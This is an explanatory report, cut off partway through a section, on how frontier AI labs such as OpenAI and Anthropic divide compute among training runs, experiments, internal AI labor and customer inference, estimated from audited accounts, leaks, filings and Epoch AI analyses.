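# How a frontier AI lab divides its compute among training, experiments, internal AI labor and customer inference

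## The four uses of a lab's compute and how outsiders measure them

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are separate companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of larger ones. All of them depend on compute, the capacity of specialized chips in data centers to do arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion. A lab can contract for more compute, but new capacity takes time to arrive. Until it does, the lab has to divide the chips it already has between uses such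 as serving customers and training the next model.

The *final training run* produces the version of a model that the lab releases. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the final run of its 2024 model Llama 3 405B. That figure comes from *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute AI companies have.

*Experiments* cover the rest of the computing that goes into developing models, including small-scale trial runs, tests of whether an algorithm still works at a larger scale, and models that are never released. Labs usually spend far more on experiments than on the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at about 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, and OpenAI's share in 2024 was lower still. Compute for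 experiments can grow even when the final run shrinks. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

*Internal AI labor* means using a lab's finished models to do the lab's own work. Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic* recounts an example that Anthropic described in September 2026, in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At the highest price Sacra lists, $50 per million tokens, a customer would have paid about $10,500 for the same work.

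*Customer inference* is running a trained model for people outside the lab, such as when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe or a software company sends Claude a thousand documents. The *serving share* is the fraction of the lab's compute used for customer inference, and the rest is research compute.

Some work is hard to place, because the same arithmetic can serve different purposes. The definitions here go by purpose.

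- Synthetic data is text that one model writes so that a later model can learn from it. The chips do exactly what they would do for a customer, but the output stays in the lab, so it belongs with experiments.
- In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of the chip time can go into writing the attempts, which is inference. It counts toward the final training run if the released model contains the result, and toward experiments if not.
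- Free users are customers, even when they pay nothing. They may still bring in money: OpenAI has tested advertisements in ChatGPT's free tier.
- Staff who use the lab's own products are employing internal AI labor. Anthropic's 15-person chip team has used Claude for engineering and design, according to press reports that Sacra cites, possibly on the same servers that handle paying customers.

An outsider who somehow counted every chip doing inference would therefore overstate the serving share, perhaps by a lot.

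The split matters most in a takeoff, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Research needs workers to come up with ideas and write code, and experiments to find out which ideas work. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips. Their experiments need chips too, and the only large stock at hand is the one that earns the lab's revenue. A lab in that position could move compute from customers to research, called *diversion* here. Using AI to do AI research is close to the labs' own plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI.

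### Dollars, chips, power and operations

Outsiders measure compute in dollars spent, chips, electrical power or arithmetic operations, and each use's share of the same fleet can depend on the unit.

Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert them to H100 equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

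The size of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's in 2025 depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. At the end of the year, it had about 74% of OpenAI's capacity measured in power (1.4 gigawatts against 1.9) and about 68% measured in H100 equivalents (1.19 million against 1.74 million). Timing may explain part of the difference between these percentages, since spending covers the whole year while power is measured at the end, and OpenAI's capacity tripled during the year. Epoch AI also suggests that Anthropic's chips were cheaper, or that the figures were accounted for differently.

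The choice of unit can also change the split within one lab. Suppose a lab gives 100 megawatts of Trainium2 chips to research and 100 megawatts of Nvidia and Google chips to serving customers. Serving then gets 50% of the power. Epoch AI's figures are 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt for the Trainium2 chips and 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips, so serving gets 56% of the compute measured in H100 equivalents.

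Operations are harder to get at, because chips rarely work at their paper speed. Denain and Wu link operations to dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that the chip achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Epoch AI's low estimate for training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is 10²⁵ operations. Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations on that chip cost about $22 million at 25% utilization and $112 million at 5%.

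Both rates are plausible. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main stage of training. For reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests that people outside the labs know the number only roughly. They also give reasons to expect a lower rate for either research or serving. Experiments waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, while inference uses chips less fully than training does.

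A hypothetical lab has a $10 billion compute budget and pays $2 per hour for each H100 equivalent. Its utilization is the number of operations its chips perform in a year divided by the number they could perform in 8-bit arithmetic at full speed around the clock, so idle hours lower it. This example assumes 20% utilization for research, which loses time to failed jobs and waiting, and 30% for serving, where steady demand lets the lab process many requests together. Using one rate for all research is a simplification.

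| Use | Spending | H100 equivalents, all year | Utilization | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $1 billion | 57,000 | 20% | 0.71 × 10²⁷ |
| Experiments | $4 billion | 228,000 | 20% | 2.85 × 10²⁷ |
| Internal AI labor | $1 billion | 57,000 | 20% | 0.71 × 10²⁷ |
| Customer inference | $4 billion | 228,000 | 30% | 4.27 × 10²⁷ |

Serving accounts for 40% of the lab's compute in dollars and 50% in operations. Swapping the two utilization rates would lower the operations share to 31% without changing what the lab spends. Chip count is the more useful measure of how much compute the lab could divert from serving to other uses. If the lab moved all 228,000 serving chips to experiments, they would presumably run at the research rate and perform 2.85 × 10²⁷ operations a year, a third fewer than they did for customers.

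### Where compute sits in company accounts

Company accounts are mostly in dollars and commonly group expenses by function. *Cost of revenue* is what a company spends to deliver what it sells, which for a lab is largely customer inference. *Research and development* covers final training runs, experiments and researchers' pay. *Sales and marketing* can include compute too, because a lab may treat free use as a way to win paying customers.

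The *inference gross margin* is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of serving customers, but not research costs. If the invented lab has revenue of $10 billion, its margin is 60%. If it then counts the $1 billion it spends serving free users as sales and marketing, the margin rises to 70%. An outsider who looks only at cost of revenue would then put the serving share at 30% instead of 40%, even though the lab's use of its chips hasn't changed.

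Outsiders can also use a lab's gross margin to estimate its inference cost, and from that the share of its compute that serves customers. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference cost from press reports of $4.5 billion in 2025 revenue and a 40% gross margin. Those figures imply an inference cost of $2.7 billion, compared with a reported $4.1 billion for research compute. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI could use the documents from their stock market listings.

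| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Serving share in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Anthropic figure depends only moderately on the gross margin. The serving share would be 43% if the true margin were 30%, and 35% if it were 50%. Mistaking another ratio for the gross margin is a bigger risk. In the June 2026 quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, but that spending includes training new models (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). Sacra states that the ratio "does not establish a gross margin."

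None of these figures lists internal AI labor separately. When an engineer uses coding agents to work on a training program, the cost belongs in research and development, and when a salesperson has a model draft a proposal, it belongs in sales and marketing. The lab could separate these costs using its usage logs, but outsiders do not have the logs. The make of the chips a lab rents is also a poor guide to how it uses them. Anthropic, for example, has built software that assigns its workloads across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud companies, as Forlini describes.

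Sales through cloud companies also complicate the estimates, because labs account for them differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own machines, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI found that Anthropic records everything the customer pays as its own revenue, pays for the compute, and lists the partner's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, recorded only its 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If $100 of sales took $40 of compute to serve, Anthropic's method would show $100 of revenue and $40 of compute, while OpenAI's would show $20 of revenue and no compute. Including or excluding the partner's machines may change estimates of these labs' compute by 10–25%.

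A lab's ability to divert compute depends more on who controls the machines than on who pays for them. Epoch AI notes that a lab may be unable to reassign a partner's chips to research. If the invented lab's partners ran another $1 billion of compute for its models, the serving share would rise from 40% to 45%, but the lab could still be sure of moving only $4 billion.

### How far to trust each kind of figure

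Audited accounts in a public filing are the most reliable source, because an outside auditor has checked them and the company is liable for what it publishes. MiniMax's and Z.ai's annual figures are of this kind, and Anthropic's are too, with some reservations. Anthropic warns on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, that the information "is not complete and may be changed," and quarterly figures in such filings ordinarily don't get a full audit. Even a perfect audit wouldn't show how a company divides its compute if the company reports only a total, as Anthropic did for the first half of 2026. That total was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

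Leaked accounts rank just below. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats it as "reported, not filed," which seems right because an auditor checked the numbers, but readers depend on a reporter for the accompanying definitions and notes. A leaked document can also be a draft. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) covered Anthropic's prospectus about four weeks before the company made it public.

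Figures that companies give to investors are even less certain, and Anthropic's can now be checked against filed figures. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary of press reports, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and a projection of $10.9 billion for the second. The filed figures were $4.731 billion and $11.555 billion, so the first was within 2% and the projection was about 6% too low. The projection for operating profit was much less accurate, at $559 million compared with an actual $974 million. Investor documents may also be self-serving, especially when they describe a competitor. For example, the 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

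Outside estimates come last, although a good one states its uncertainty. Epoch AI draws many random values for each unknown, reports the median result with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and acknowledges "some guesswork." Its two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 were reassuringly close, at 1.74 million H100 equivalents based on power and 1.64 million based on cloud spending. For a year earlier, they were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. The range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is wide, from 1.01 to 2.55 million, mainly because Google does not disclose how much of its fleet the lab gets. Estimates are also only as good as their inputs, and the one for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 starts from the OpenAI memo.

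## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on cloud compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to inference. Only about $500 million of the research spending went to final training runs for released models. OpenAI owned very few chips that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all of its compute. Inference's share of compute spending rose from about a quarter in 2024 to roughly 40–50% in 2025, and OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 imply a drop to about a third.

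### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024

The yearly totals come from press reports. OpenAI gave investors financial documents in September 2024, and The Information and the New York Times reported figures from them: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference compute, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years." Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so a $1 billion charge in 2024 can represent more than $1 billion of compute. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion. Training and research then add up to $5 billion, and inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, of which inference is 26%.

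Epoch AI adds "training" and "research" together because it does not know how OpenAI separates them. The two-year period is a guess. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also considers a four-year period, which would make research compute $7 billion and the serving share 20%. If OpenAI simply spent $1 billion on research compute in 2024, total research compute would be $4 billion and the serving share 31%.

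OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that $7 billion is too high a figure for its research compute in 2024. According to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, all research and development that year cost $7.81 billion, including researchers' pay. Research compute of $7 billion would leave very little for salaries, unless the audited accounts spread some of the compute cost over later years.

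The $1.8 billion inference figure is also uncertain, because the documents dated from September and the last quarter of 2024 was a projection. Epoch AI compared the figure with revenue of about $3.7 billion and found the resulting margin of about 50% plausible. But the audited cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, for a margin of 28%. Some of that cost may not be inference. Microsoft was taking 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or about $740 million, under a long-standing agreement. If OpenAI booked that payment under cost of revenue, about $1.9 billion would remain for inference and the other costs in that category. If the whole $2.65 billion was inference, inference's share of compute spending was 35%. A range of a quarter to a third for 2024 seems fair.

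No press report gave the cost of OpenAI's final training runs, so Epoch AI estimated them one by one. The largest was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machines than about the number of operations, so it used this formula:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

It put the number of chips at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and on an outside estimate. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024, and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range has a 10% chance of being too high and a 10% chance of being too low. The midpoints (geometric means) are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The three low values would give $130 million and the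 three high values $1.19 billion, but all three inputs are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

For the other models Epoch AI estimated operations and converted them to dollars. At the earlier rate of about $22 million per 10²⁵ operations, the middle of each range gives roughly these costs:

| Final training run | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | $390 million |
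| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ operations | $50 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 0.1–10 × 10²⁵ operations | $22 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1–1 × 10²⁵ operations | $7 million |
| Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 | 1–30% of the compute of the models they build on | $3 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $5 million |

The sum is about $480 million, or 9.6% of $5 billion, which matches the share that Epoch AI published. If the percentages in the last two rows apply to each model separately, the total rises by perhaps $20 million. GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of the sum, so the estimate depends mostly on that one run. Final runs were still a minority of research compute, since they would make up only about a quarter of it even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.19 billion, its extreme high value.

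A lab pays for a training run months before it releases the model, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's spending in calendar 2024 with the models that OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. Counting only releases in calendar 2024 would have excluded GPT-4.5 and reduced the estimate for final runs from $500 million to about $90 million, or less than 2% of research compute. GPT-4.5 belongs in the 2024 total if it did train from May to September, but a one-quarter delay can't fit every model. The estimate omits any final run that OpenAI paid for in 2024 if it released the model after March 2025.

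Such runs are therefore part of the remaining $4.5 billion or so. The rest of that money went to experiments (including basic research, synthetic data and failed jobs) and to any internal AI labor, which isn't listed separately in the press figures. The $3 billion listed as training in the investor documents is six times Epoch AI's figure for final runs, so OpenAI's "training" must consist largely of what this report calls experiments.

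In 2024, OpenAI could have freed about $500 million of compute for experiments by canceling every final training run, or $1.8 billion by serving no customers.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The OpenAI calculation covers only one company in one year, with one dominant model, so Denain and Wu repeated it for MiniMax and Z.ai. Those companies' research totals are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from the documents for their January 2026 stock market listings. The cost of the final runs is again an estimate, based on Epoch AI's database of AI models and assuming the same one-quarter delay between spending and release.

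| Company and period | Research compute | Final training runs | Share | Other research compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute as either Chinese company, and all three spent most of it on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu expect final runs to keep their chips busier than experiments do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

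The differences between the companies are relevant to Denain and Wu's argument about how cheaply a follower can catch up. A company at the frontier has to run experiments to find out which of many plausible research directions work at scale. A company further back can skip some of those experiments. It can read published papers, pick up rumors, train on a leading model's output, or study a model's behavior to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps the follower decide where to look. If Denain and Wu are right, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs.

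MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would directly reduce the experiments it needs to run. Z.ai doesn't fit well, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Weak signs suggest that Z.ai learned from a leading model too. Testers at Andon Labs found that its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu put little weight on this because a model could pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

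MiniMax's high share, the best evidence for the catch-up argument, also depends heavily on an estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only place its training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure is too low, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves Hailuo's experiments in the total.

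Sources also conflict on MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025. If $142 million covers nine months and the missing quarter cost as much as the others, final runs were about 17% of research compute instead of 23%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosed total covers computing services bought from other companies but not the hardware it owned.

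Three companies are too few to settle the question, even with perfect numbers. The OpenAI figures are for 2024 and most of the Chinese figures are for 2025, when training methods had changed. A follower that runs fewer experiments may also make its final runs smaller, in which case its costs fall but the share going to experiments stays the same. The comparison does support the narrower claim that experiments use most of the research compute at both small and large companies.

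### The 2025 accounts

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's spending on research compute to grow to about $9 billion that year, based on projections reported by The Information. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) later put it at $8.3 billion and estimated inference spending at about $8.8 billion, using revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%. On these figures, inference made up 51% of the combined spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also describes the 2025 split as roughly even.

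The audited accounts that Zitron obtained can be used as a check. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI's June 2026 filing for a stock market listing was confidential, so the leaked accounts are the closest thing outsiders have to a public filing. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Of which paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | – |
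| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

The accounts have no separate line for compute, but the payments to Microsoft approximate it, because Microsoft mainly sells OpenAI computing. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion in payments listed under research and development went mostly to training models. If so, spending on research compute was well above the $8.3 billion and $9 billion estimates, even without counting what OpenAI paid other cloud companies.

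Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in 2025 OpenAI spent $4.6 billion on research staff, $1 billion on data, and $400 million on offices and administration. Subtracting these from $19.18 billion leaves about $13.2 billion as a rough upper limit for research compute. OpenAI therefore probably spent between $10.6 billion and $13.2 billion on research compute, although the staff estimate is also rough.

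Inference spending is harder to estimate. Sacra puts it at $8.4 billion in 2025, near the $8.8 billion that Sevilla and colleagues use. The audited cost of revenue is lower than both, at $7.5 billion. If these press figures are right, at least $0.9 billion of inference must be recorded under another line. That would also help explain why the press reported a 33% gross margin, while Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates 43% from the audited figures.

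| Basis for the 2025 estimate | Research compute | Customer inference | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press figures | $8.3 billion | $8.8 billion | 51% |
| Audited payments to Microsoft | $10.6 billion | $6.6 billion | 38% |
| Audited research payments to Microsoft, press figure for inference | $10.6 billion | $8.8 billion | 45% |

The row for Microsoft counts cost of revenue plus sales and marketing as inference. It leaves out other cloud companies on both sides, and some of the $6.6 billion may be Microsoft's 20% cut of OpenAI's revenue. If the $6.6 billion includes the full cut, about $2.6 billion, then only $4 billion was for inference and the serving share on Microsoft's machines was 27%, the lowest figure the accounts can reasonably support. The 45% may also be a little high, since it would fall to 40% if research compute were $13.2 billion.

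In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, Zitron used other leaked documents to report that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference at Microsoft Azure in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Zitron concluded that inference cost more than OpenAI earned. The audited accounts don't fit that conclusion, because they show that OpenAI paid Microsoft only $6.6 billion under cost of revenue and sales and marketing combined in all of 2025. If both sets of documents are accurate, OpenAI recorded at least $2.1 billion of its Azure inference spending under research and development.

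That is possible, because a cloud bill may not separate answers to customers from the inference used in reinforcement learning and synthetic data. But the Azure documents also show payments to Microsoft. At 20% of revenue, those payments imply revenue of at least $4.3 billion in those nine months, far below what the audited total for the year suggests. Zitron could not reconcile the numbers either. The documents and the accounts probably measure different things, and the audited figures deserve more weight.

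Every version puts the serving share above Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 26%, though the lowest is 27%. Research compute roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the cost of running models quadrupled, according to The Decoder's account of reporting by The Information. Part of the rise in the serving share was unplanned, because demand for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's models among developers exceeded the company's expectations, and it had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice. OpenAI had forecast that its gross margin would rise from 40% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, but it fell to 33%, according to The Information's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*.

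*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, discloses that the company's computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Power roughly tripled each year. Because newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch AI calculates that computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, reaching 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 38–51% serving share of spending also applied to chips, serving customers would use about 670,000 to 890,000 H100 equivalents.

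That range depends on a dollar buying the same capacity in research and in serving, which is doubtful. Friar writes that OpenAI trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume workloads on cheaper infrastructure. Customers might then have a larger share of the chips than of the spending, but the chips OpenAI chose for cheap serving might be less useful for training. The range also applies a full year's split to the fleet at the end of the year, when many of the chips were new.

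### Free users and Microsoft's machines

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying subscribers as of February 2026, according to Obsolete. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report in The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. Free users therefore accounted for 40–50% of inference spending, or about $4 billion. PitchBook (2026) gives a lower estimate, $2.9 billion for 910 million nonpaying users, or about $3.20 per person per year.

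The press figures give a serving share of 51% if free users count as customers. If free use is treated as marketing and only paying users count, the share is 26% with The Information's figures and 35% with PitchBook's. Free users also matter for diversion, because chips that serve them bring in much less money than chips that serve subscribers. Sacra puts OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion in August 2026.

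Sources conflict on where OpenAI records the cost of free use. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI put it in sales and marketing in the first half of 2025, because reported spending in that category was $2 billion, compared with an earlier report of $300 million for all of 2024. PitchBook treats the 33% gross margin as reflecting this cost, which would place it in cost of revenue. A quotation that a reader posted under the Obsolete article supports PitchBook, but the reader did not name its source.

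The audited payments suggest that both may be partly right. Microsoft received only $527 million of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending in 2025. If OpenAI recorded all $4 billion of free use in that category, at least $3.5 billion of it must have run on other companies' machines. That seems like too much, since Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue. But cost of revenue is too small to include the full $8.4–8.8 billion of inference. OpenAI probably splits the cost of free use between the two categories, and neither category alone gives the serving share.

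Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, through Azure and in products such as the Copilot assistant. OpenAI's compute figures presumably exclude the compute used for this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that including it might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, with an upper bound of 50%. Four months later, Epoch AI's high estimate was roughly 25%.

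If OpenAI's own fleet has 100 units of compute and 50 of them serve customers, adding 25 units that serve customers at Microsoft would raise the serving share from 50% to 60% (75 of 125). The same addition would raise a 38% share to 50%. For 2024, it would raise a 26% share to 41%. Adding 50 units, the upper bound, would raise a 50% share to 67%.

The audited accounts suggest a smaller addition. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. If the whole payment was OpenAI's 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, those sales were about $1.5 billion. At a 33% margin, they would have required about $1 billion of compute, or 6% of what OpenAI used itself. This estimate could easily be too low, because Microsoft may not owe a share on some products that use OpenAI's models, such as Copilot, and the two companies may have offset some payments against each other.

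The 25% hardly matters for diversion, because OpenAI does not control Microsoft's machines. Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted, which was a financial reason to count those machines. The companies renegotiated their agreement that month, and OpenAI no longer receives a share. Microsoft's machines still belong in a count of the compute used worldwide to run OpenAI's models, but they are no longer very useful for working out how OpenAI divides its own compute.

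### The budget for 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year (Reuters, *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, 2026). That is about three times Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025, $16.3 billion. It also exceeds OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of about $36 billion, according to Stan (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

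Brockman's figure is a total, and the split comes from less reliable sources. Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026. For research compute, Claw Times, a small news site, gives roughly $30 billion, based on investor documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained. Claw Times credits the details to Digital Today, a Korean outlet whose article gives $121 billion for research computing in 2028. The $30 billion figure is thus several steps removed from the investor documents, though it is at least consistent with Brockman's total.

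The two projections add up to $44 billion and give a serving share of 32%. That leaves about $6 billion of Brockman's $50 billion unexplained. The serving share is 28% if all of the remainder goes to research and 40% if it all goes to customers.

A low serving share depends on OpenAI spending a much smaller part of its revenue on inference. Inference costs of $14.1 billion on revenue of $36 billion would mean a gross margin of about 61%, compared with 33% in 2025. OpenAI expects margins of 52–67% in the coming years, according to The Decoder, citing The Information, but it missed its 2025 margin forecast by 13 percentage points. If the margin stayed at 33%, inference would cost about $24 billion, and the serving share of a fixed $50 billion budget would be 48%, nearly the same as the year before.

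OpenAI's longer-term forecasts have a similar split. The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* reports that the company expects to spend $665 billion on running and training its AI through 2030. The Decoder's account of the forecasts puts training at nearly $440 billion. If "training" includes experiments, that leaves about $225 billion, or 34%, for running models. OpenAI evidently planned to give research about two-thirds of its compute for years, without assuming an emergency shift away from customers.

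OpenAI would serve customers more each year. In the projections for 2026, its inference spending rises by about 60% and its research compute roughly triples. Because research grows faster, moving all customer inference compute to research would increase research compute by 47% in 2026, compared with 62–106% in 2025, depending on which row of the 2025 estimates is right.

The totals have changed since OpenAI made these forecasts, and the split may have changed too. In February 2026 the company told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Stan reports that a July presentation gives a figure of about $856 billion for 2026 through 2030, which is 43% more. Some of the increase may come from a change of definition, since the February target was for compute and the July figure covers computing power and infrastructure.

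## Anthropic's IPO prospectus

Anthropic has published its own figures, while outsiders have to piece together OpenAI's split from leaked accounts and investor forecasts. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026. The first version covered results through June, and an amendment of November 2 added the third quarter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, set a price range for the shares.

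Anthropic recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion. The expense total is about as reliable as any figure for a lab's compute. The split between research and customers is less certain, but most of the money went to research, and probably between a quarter and a third went to serving customers.

### How the first-half bill divides

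Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the $8.945 billion went to research and development and less than a third went to serving Claude's customers. A third would be $2.98 billion, so research and development received at least $5.96 billion. Downing attributes the split to the prospectus but describes the customers' portion as estimated. Some estimation is hard to avoid because, although Anthropic knows what it paid each cloud company, its accountants need a rule for dividing the cost if the same chips serve customers during the working day and run experiments at night.

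R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development expense for the same six months at $9.74 billion. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it must include other costs, such as researchers' pay, and should not be read as the research side of this split.

The $9.74 billion of research and development spending allows a rough test of Downing's split. If customers received a third of the compute, that spending would consist of $5.96 billion for compute and $3.78 billion for everything else. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts personnel costs for the entire company at $1.857 billion in the second quarter, including stock awards. Two quarters at that rate come to $3.71 billion, so pay would not quite account for the $3.78 billion even if every employee were a researcher. If customers received 40% of the compute, the non-compute spending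 to account for would rise to $4.4 billion. Spending on data and contractors could make up the difference, so the test is weak, but it favors a customer share below a third.

None of these figures shows Anthropic's internal use of Claude separately. Downing's research portion presumably includes agents that write training code, but not Claude's work for the sales, legal and finance staff. If that office work made up 5% of the first-half bill, about $450 million, and customer inference made up 27%, an analyst who counted everything outside research and development as customer inference would overstate its share as 32%.

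### An 85% margin and a 41% margin

The day after the filing, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centers, released a round-table discussion of it. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account by 许 with a translated transcript, reports two margins from that discussion. The inference gross margin was 85%, so serving customers cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The "compute margin" was 41%, which appears to be the share of revenue left for salaries, cloud partners' cuts and profit after paying for all compute, including research compute.

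许 presents both as SemiAnalysis's measures, although Joey Brookhart, one of the analysts, said that Anthropic had provided data on compute margins. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* also uses the 85% figure in discussing the prospectus. The figure is therefore probably based on numbers from Anthropic, but it deserves less trust than a figure in the company's accounts.

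| Figure | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure expense, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | Anthropic's accounts |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 in the second quarter, $1.72 in the third | Chart in Anthropic's filing |
| Customers' share of first-half compute | Less than a third | Estimate that Downing attributes to the filing |
| Inference gross margin | 85% | SemiAnalysis, discussing the filing |
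| Compute margin | 41% | SemiAnalysis, discussing the filing |

The 85% margin provides a way to check Downing's split:

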